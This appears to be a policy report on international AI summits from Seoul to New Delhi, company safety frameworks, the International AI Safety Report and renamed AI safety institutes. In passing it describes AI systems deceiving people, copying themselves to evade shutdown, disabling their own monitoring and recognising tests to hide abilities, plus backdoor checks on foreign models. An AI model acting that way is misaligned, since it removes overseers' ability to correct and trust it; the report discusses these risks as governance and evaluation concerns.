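South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

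Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Suppose a developer fears that its model could help untrained people make a pathogen. It gives volunteers a set of planning tasks, and they complete 10% of them without the model. The developer decides that 25% would be intolerable. The volunteers complete 40% with a version of the model that has no safeguards, so the developer adds filters that block dangerous questions. If the volunteers now complete 15%, the developer may release the model. If they learn to get around the filters and reach 35%, it has to find better safeguards. If nothing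 brings the figure below 25%, the developer has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The promise covers only the risk that remains after a company applies its safeguards, so a dangerous ability is no reason to stop if the safeguards work. The developer chose the 25% itself. Companies agreed to explain how they set their thresholds and to take input from their home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to approve the figure. The EU's Code of Practice later used much the same procedure, with the same weakness.

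The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

### Ten frameworks by the deadline

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil-society tracker released after that date. According to the tracker, six of the sixteen original signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

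*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early 2025 list by METR, helps explain these numbers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed published frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies and one from Magic. Among the rest of the sixteen, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework was about AI on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. So about ten companies published a framework on time, but only six published everything they had promised.

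The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group found every company's risk thresholds vague and gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic.

By December 2025, the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and twelve of them had frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their contents. Nine of the twelve had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Most of the frameworks covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only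 Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation, one of the four risks the EU specifies.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute say four of those six companies later weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so its reviewers may judge the changes harshly. Still, a promise to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, and these companies had been among the few to put it fully in writing.

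### Severe risks in the ministers' statement

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement of their own on 22 May 2024. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new participants. The text appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. The first was that a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was that a model could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They gave no similar description of cyberattacks, although cybersecurity had been prominent at Bletchley.

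The wording was much more useful to a laboratory than the Bletchley phrase "issues of control", because a tester can give a model access to a few computers and see whether it copies itself from one to another. Ministers also accepted that governments should promote credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

In the most ambitious passage, ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to set thresholds at which a risk would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. Shared thresholds would have corrected the main weakness of the companies' promise, which was that a developer could choose a generous limit for itself. But the plan did not commit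 anyone to accept the proposals.

Seoul also widened the agenda. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own part of their statement. Frontier risk began to share the programme with other goals at the same summit where governments wrote their most precise description of it.

### Who writes the scientific report

The countries at Bletchley had also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. A team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published the interim version before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

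Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, including a panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Britain's AI institute and Mila, a research centre in Quebec, provided the secretariat. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts, but the writers, rather than the companies or governments, had full discretion over the content.

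The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, was commissioned to summarise what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, without recommending policies. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act only after the harm has happened.

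The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100 contributors. Its list of countries with experts on the panel matches the 2025 list except that it omits the United States, which an official from the Department of Commerce had represented in 2025. The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete.

Both editions divide risks by their cause:

- **Malicious use:** someone uses AI to do harm, as in fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation, or biological and chemical attacks.
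- **Malfunctions:** AI does harm that nobody intended. This category includes unreliable answers and loss of control, and in 2025 it also included bias.
- **Systemic risks:** harm comes from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

### Six systemic risks in 2025 and two in 2026

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already covered most of the systemic category: jobs, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment and privacy. The January 2025 edition listed six systemic risks. A year later, only one of them still had its own section, and the experts had added another.

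| Systemic risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones | No effect on total employment in studies of Denmark and the United States, but signs of lower demand for young workers in some jobs |
| Global divide in AI research | The United States produced 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023 | No separate section |
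| Market concentration and single points of failure | A few companies dominate, so one flaw could disrupt finance or health care on a broad scale | No separate section |
| Environment | Growing use of energy, water and raw materials, with no clear sign of a slowdown | Outside the scope |
| Privacy | Models can leak or infer personal information, but researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations | Outside the scope |
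| Copyright | Legal uncertainty leads companies to disclose less about their data, which hinders outside safety research | Outside the scope |
| Human autonomy | No separate section | Doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it |

The 60% figure is one study's estimate of the share of jobs that AI could affect, and an affected worker may become more productive instead of unemployed. Among American firms that used AI, 27% said in a survey that it had replaced some tasks, but only 5% reported a change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. Bengio's team found clearer harm in particular occupations. In the four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%.

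Even a modest number of dismissals matters because, according to research on earlier job losses, workers who lose a job involuntarily may earn 5–30% less for up to 20 years, even after they find new work. Their risk of death rises by 50–100% in the first year after losing the job.

By the second edition, the experts had better evidence on employment. The Danish and American studies found no overall effect, but other research found that in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen among younger Americans and held steady or risen among older workers. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

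These results are compatible, because losses among new entrants can be too small to change the national total. Most of the studies measure whether AI could do a job's tasks, since there is little data on which employers use it. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, so studies of earlier years could have missed effects that came later.

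The new section on autonomy is about whether AI weakens people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI more had lower scores for critical thinking, but the survey relied on self-assessment, and people who think less critically may simply use AI more.

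Emotional dependence is another concern. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% showed signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million and 490,000 people, respectively. The second figure does not separate out people who would have been ill anyway, and the experts found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

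The experts narrowed the scope of the second edition, in 2026, to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left bias, the environment, privacy and copyright to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the UN. They argued that a careful review is most valuable for frontier risks because the uncertainty there is greatest. As a result, anyone who read only this edition would learn little about several harms that AI was already causing.

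### Loss of control under two headings

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists none of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice under "Systemic risks". It puts cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. It mentions in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic" differently.

The labels differ because the experts sorted risks by cause, while EU lawmakers wanted to know which models could do large-scale harm. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and keeps working after its operator tries to shut it down. The report classes this as malicious use if a criminal told the agent to do it, and as a malfunction if the agent did it unprompted. The Code requires the developer to consider it as a loss-of-control risk in both cases.

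The EU's approach is more practical for a developer testing a model before release, because the model's ability to escape is the same whoever gives the order. The cause matters more after an incident, when investigators need to know whether to look for a criminal or a fault in the model.

The two meanings can also mislead anyone who tries to measure attention to systemic risk. Systemic risks in the report's sense took up about 39 of the 87 pages on the three categories in the January 2025 edition (45%), and about 12 of 51 in the 2026 edition (24%). But the subjects that the EU calls systemic took up a larger share than before. Malicious use had 26 pages in both editions, so its share rose from 30% to 51%, and the share for loss of control rose from about 11% to 16%.

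*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk. It attributes systemic risks to widespread deployment and "not exclusively model-level capabilities", whereas the EU's definition ties them to those capabilities. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk" for dangers close to those that the EU calls systemic.

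The 2025 edition reported broad consensus that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although experts disagreed about the next several years. The 2026 edition reached the same conclusion about current systems, but added that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. It considered evidence published before December 2025, so its conclusion predates the incidents of the summer of 2026.

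### Narrow summits and what they produced

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations complained in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the people most affected by AI had little part in the summit. The participants' list supports some of this criticism. Only three of the 28 countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and the leaders' session on testing brought a few rich countries together with the companies whose products they wanted to test. The companies had to be involved because only they could give testers access to the models, but that does not explain why workers' representatives had such a small role.

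The critics also objected to the focus on future catastrophes. The governments at Bletchley called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but the agenda they agreed covered only frontier risk. The declaration offered no specific help to people such as tenants whose applications an algorithm had unfairly rejected.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition of the scientific report, makes an engineer's version of this criticism. It argues that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. A hospital's triage model might work exactly as its developers intended and still endanger patients if overworked nurses have no time to question its advice. Tests of the model alone would miss this danger, and both summits relied heavily on tests of models.

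Bengio welcomed the voluntary Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Six of the sixteen companies then missed the first deadline, which suggests he was right.

The best defence of the narrow focus is that it led to commitments specific enough for outsiders to check. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time, describes them as "more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments", but says that few people examined what such policies contained. The post mentions policies from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. Some of the others might have written one anyway, since Anthropic's dates from September 2023, before the first summit, but the Seoul deadline very probably led several of them to do so sooner.

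The governments' general promises about fairness and inclusion had no deadline and no list of companies, so nobody could count who had kept them. But the governments gave themselves until the Paris summit in February 2025 to propose common thresholds for severe risk.

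## The Paris summit of 2025 and the renaming of the safety institutes

The final statement of the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it contains no common thresholds for severe risk, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals by then. Over the next ten months, the British and American AI safety institutes and the international network they belonged to all removed the word "safety" from their names. The summit and the institutes dropped almost opposite subjects, so these events were not a single retreat.

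### Five themes and one paragraph on safety

France hosted the summit at the Grand Palais, with India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the five themes France chose:

- public service AI;
- the future of work;
- innovation and culture;
- trust in AI;
- global governance of AI.

The organisers also had three objectives: to give many more people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to reduce the harm AI does to the environment, and to make global governance effective and inclusive.

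The summit was also much larger than the first one. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries came to Paris. CSIS thinks the larger size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment.

In the statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, safe and ethical AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. One paragraph deals directly with safety. In it, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the resulting voluntary commitments. They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity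 of information and to continue work on transparency. The first promise is the closest the statement comes to any of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, since one of them, harmful manipulation, can involve false information.

Systemic risks as the International AI Safety Report defines them received much more attention. The report's January 2025 edition lists six, and the Paris signatories mentioned five of them in some form: jobs, the global divide, market concentration, the environment and intellectual property. They did not name the sixth, privacy.

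The practical results were modest. Some participants launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to support shared data, computing power and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. CSIS points out that they made no substantial commitments on the environment.

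### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. CSIS counts 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, presumably because more governments joined later. Even the lowest count is about twice the number that signed at Bletchley. China, India, Japan and most EU members signed.

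A British spokesperson complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* adds that the British government cited the "national interest". According to press reports relayed by CSIS, the US government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems.

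The United States reportedly objected to the subjects that had replaced frontier risk, while Britain said the text was too weak, so the two refusals should not both be counted as votes against AI safety. Britain's complaint was more likely about the misuse of civilian models than about military AI, though the spokesperson did not specify this. According to a note in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses, like the texts of previous summits, and Britain had accepted that limit at Bletchley and Seoul.

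### What Vance told the leaders

The US vice president, J. D. Vance, addressed the summit on 11 February. He told the leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he set out:

- to make American AI the standard for the world;
- to avoid excessive regulation;
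- to remove ideological bias from AI;
- to pursue AI growth that is good for workers.

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He accused the EU of using the Digital Services Act to push American companies into censorship, and complained that its data protection law made the European market too complicated for small firms. He also dismissed the fear that AI will take people's jobs, saying that it "will never replace human beings" and will make them more productive (extracts in Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*).

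Vance made one concession, saying that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to the transcript passages in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He immediately added that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. The AI policy researcher Brundage argued in *Emergency blog post* that this in some respects acknowledged safety more strongly than the leaked draft of the summit statement, because Vance at least admitted that there was something to worry about. That is a fair criticism of the draft, but one sentence of reassurance in a speech against regulation is not a safety policy. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech because it rejected precautionary regulation.

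Vance was more specific about security, warning other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, which he said would try to infiltrate their information infrastructure. Four months later, searching foreign AI for hidden threats became one of the American institute's official tasks.

### Investment on the main stage, safety at the side events

The largest sums announced in Paris were for investment. President Emmanuel Macron of France had secured commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years. A group of more than 60 European companies and investors pledged €150 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the Commission would add €50 billion, for a European total of €200 billion. The French and European totals may overlap.

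The Paris signatories did not mention the new International AI Safety Report in their statement, referring instead to a planned United Nations scientific panel. Bengio presented the report at many of the roughly 100 side events, some of which focused on loss of control. CSIS describes researchers, campaigners and officials who seemed to be attending "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

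The companies behaved much like the leaders. According to CSIS, none of those that had published the safety frameworks promised at Seoul presented them at the summit, and they presented new products instead. China, however, announced that it had set up a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, though this body works differently from the British and American ones.

### A retreat or a correction

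Many of the organisations that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were disappointed with Paris. Frontier models had become far more capable since 2023, and the critics thought this made safeguards more necessary. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

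Paris can also be read as correcting an agenda that had been too narrow, as unions and rights groups had complained in 2023. Before the summit, more than 100 civil-society groups issued a joint statement demanding action on the harm AI does to people and the environment, according to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*. The Paris agenda at least included these harms. Many more poor and middle-income countries also signed the summit statement, among them Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal. Australia's government saw no break with the past. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

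The idea of a correction explains France's choice of subjects, but the leaders did little about them. The civil-society groups had asked governments to phase out fossil fuels and keep computing within limits, but got an observatory instead. Macron's speech also does not fit this idea well. He described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, and CSIS observes that he chose these over fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been the basis of EU policy since 2020.

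The critics are right that the statement retreated from frontier risk. Its wider agenda did not require this, because the leaders could have added a paragraph on pathogens and loss of control without giving up the work on energy or jobs.

### The end of an American reporting duty

The United States had changed its policy before the summit. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

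Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, he justified the decision in a second order by calling existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the repeal as part of a generally hands-off approach.

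This was a bigger legal change than any of the later renamings because it ended a binding obligation on companies. It affected both frontier risk and harms such as discrimination. It did not end the American safety institute, which relied on voluntary agreements with developers, but a developer that refused to work with the institute no longer had to send its own results to the government.

### The British institute drops bias and keeps loss of control

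At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

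The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. It also planned to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services.

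Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Their account is mostly true. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes extensive tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. However, the institute had also studied manipulation and the effects of AI on society, so leaving out bias narrowed its scope.

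UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who objected that the government had promised to address a range of harms to people and society through the institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Kyle (2025) replied to this kind of concern in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would handle bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He gave no staffing or funding figures for either, so the letter does not show whether the department was replacing all of the lost work or only part of it.

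The letter is also the best evidence that loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, which the leaders in Paris had left out, and warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights.

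OECD (2026) analysts describe the renaming as a move to a broader mandate. That is right about crime and wrong about bias.

### A new mandate for the American institute

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced on 3 June 2025 that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

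Despite this language, the center kept the institute's central task of testing models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could make it harder to justify work on loss of control, which the mandate does not mention. But it leaves some room for such work, because a tester can demonstrate in a laboratory that a model disables its own monitoring.

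Lutnick also gave the center tasks that have more to do with competition between states. It had to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international standards. An official who tests American models for danger and also defends their makers against foreign rules has some reason to prefer reassuring results.

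| Subject | British institute, from February 2025 | American center, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Danger from the models themselves | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination by AI systems | Left to the ministry | Not mentioned |
| Hidden behaviour in adversaries' models | No separate task | New task |

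The two institutes thus kept in their mandates the parts of frontier risk that the Paris signatories had left out. Discrimination and effects on society, which the Paris statement included, disappeared from their mandates or moved elsewhere. Governments' own testers were still working on dangerous misuse, even though the summit texts alone give the impression that governments had lost interest in it.

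"Bias" also changed meaning in the United States. Vance had promised to remove ideological bias from AI, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The center therefore studied political bias in foreign models, but its mandate does not mention whether American models treat job applicants of different races equally.

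### The network's new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members aimed to advance the science of AI safety by sharing resources and running joint tests. After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

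The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. Britain became the network's coordinator. The announcement, published on 9 December, mentions no new budget or staff and does not report that any joint work had ended. The word "safety" appears only as part of the old name, and the word "risk" does not appear. Officials wrote instead about public trust, which they considered vital to AI adoption.

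This is the clearest case of a change in vocabulary, since a test of whether a model can write working cyberattacks is the same under either name. But the new name makes it easier for the network to drop such tests later, because scoring a model on a mathematics exam also counts as measuring advanced AI.

### Tests continued while American publication stopped

The British institute remained significant after its name changed. It had 250 employees in 2025, and nine months after the change, Opinio Juris called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind.

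The American center also kept testing models after it was renamed. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test models before and after release. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. The release reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were unreleased. It gives no starting date for this total and no breakdown by type of risk, so the total cannot show whether testing grew. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

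The center's position then became much less secure:

- **April 2026:** The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked.
- **May:** The Department of Commerce took the details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation.
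- **June:** Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June, the date given by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.
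- **July:** Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.
- **October:** The Information, a news site, reported that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the explanation of a White House official, who blamed problems of coordination with the Department of Commerce.

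By October, the center had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The pause in publication was only partial at first. In July, the center and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited this assessment but complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If so, the center was withholding findings even on the kind of bias that the administration had asked it to study. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety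 are reporting* (2026).

ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The United States spends little by comparison, but without an earlier figure, this is not evidence of a cut. The best-documented loss is in published work, and it came a year after the first renaming, so the name change does not explain it well.

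Critics of the center's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials will soften or hide its findings to please the AI industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because the center's advice might have more influence inside the government while outsiders lose the reports they need to check it.

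## The New Delhi summit of 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, governments agreed on a declaration that contained even less about frontier risk than the Paris statement, the low point for joint texts in the summit series. Risk received more attention elsewhere at the event. One of the seven official working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and loss of control was a common topic outside the main sessions.

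### How India set the agenda

India named the event the AI Impact Summit. It was the first of the series in the Global South. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission, described three goals in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*: getting countries to discuss how AI can empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms.

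Singh said that the safety of frontier models was still "on the table", but that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of two years without one. The models had also changed, and earlier in February, as Transformer noted, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest ones.

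Voluntary measures appealed to some Indian strategists as well as to Washington. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper from an Indian defence think tank, recommended "accountable voluntary mechanisms" and outcomes that served India's strategic interests. The declaration was voluntary but lacked the accountability that the paper had recommended.

### What the endorsers agreed to

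The declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a short passage on each of the seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras". In each, the endorsers "recognise" or "take note of" something the working groups produced.

| Theme | Main output |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading AI more widely |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
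| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a handbook on infrastructure |

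The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no deadline, budget or required test. It comes closest to a promise in saying that countries will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty.

The declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, reported and the full text confirms. It does include a passage on security, in which the endorsers note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of secure AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. CEPA slightly misquotes the first part, so that the security aspects themselves "remain important". The endorsers made the weaker claim that it is important to understand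 those aspects better.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, already contains that passage word for word, so last-minute bargaining did not weaken it.

The declaration also covers little of what the International AI Safety Report calls systemic risk. The Paris signatories had mentioned five of the six risks in the report's 2025 edition. The New Delhi endorsers dealt with three (access to AI, workers' skills and energy use) and did not mention market concentration, copyright or privacy. They treated access and skills mainly as opportunities, and wrote about retraining people for an "AI driven economy" without saying that anyone might lose a job. The declaration had less than the Paris text on both kinds of systemic risk, so the wider agenda did not simply replace one kind with the other.

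### What the American signature meant

The final list has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CEPA's figure of 91 countries comes from an earlier count that combined countries and organisations, which IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February. The United States, China, Britain and all 27 EU members endorsed the text. Adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, also endorsed it, which suggests that it required little of its signatories.

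The New Delhi text left out most of the language that the United States had reportedly objected to in the Paris statement. The words "inclusive", "diversity", "climate" and "environment" do not appear in it. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, made clear that US policy had not softened. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

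Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the text contained nothing the administration opposed, so signing it is only slight evidence of such openness. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had rejected the Paris statement over points on which the New Delhi text is hardly better.

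### Two promises from companies

On 19 February a group of AI developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two promises the group made.

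One was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This could fill a gap in the evidence on employment. But if a company reports that 8% of its users' requests concern accounting, officials still won't know whether any accountants have lost work.

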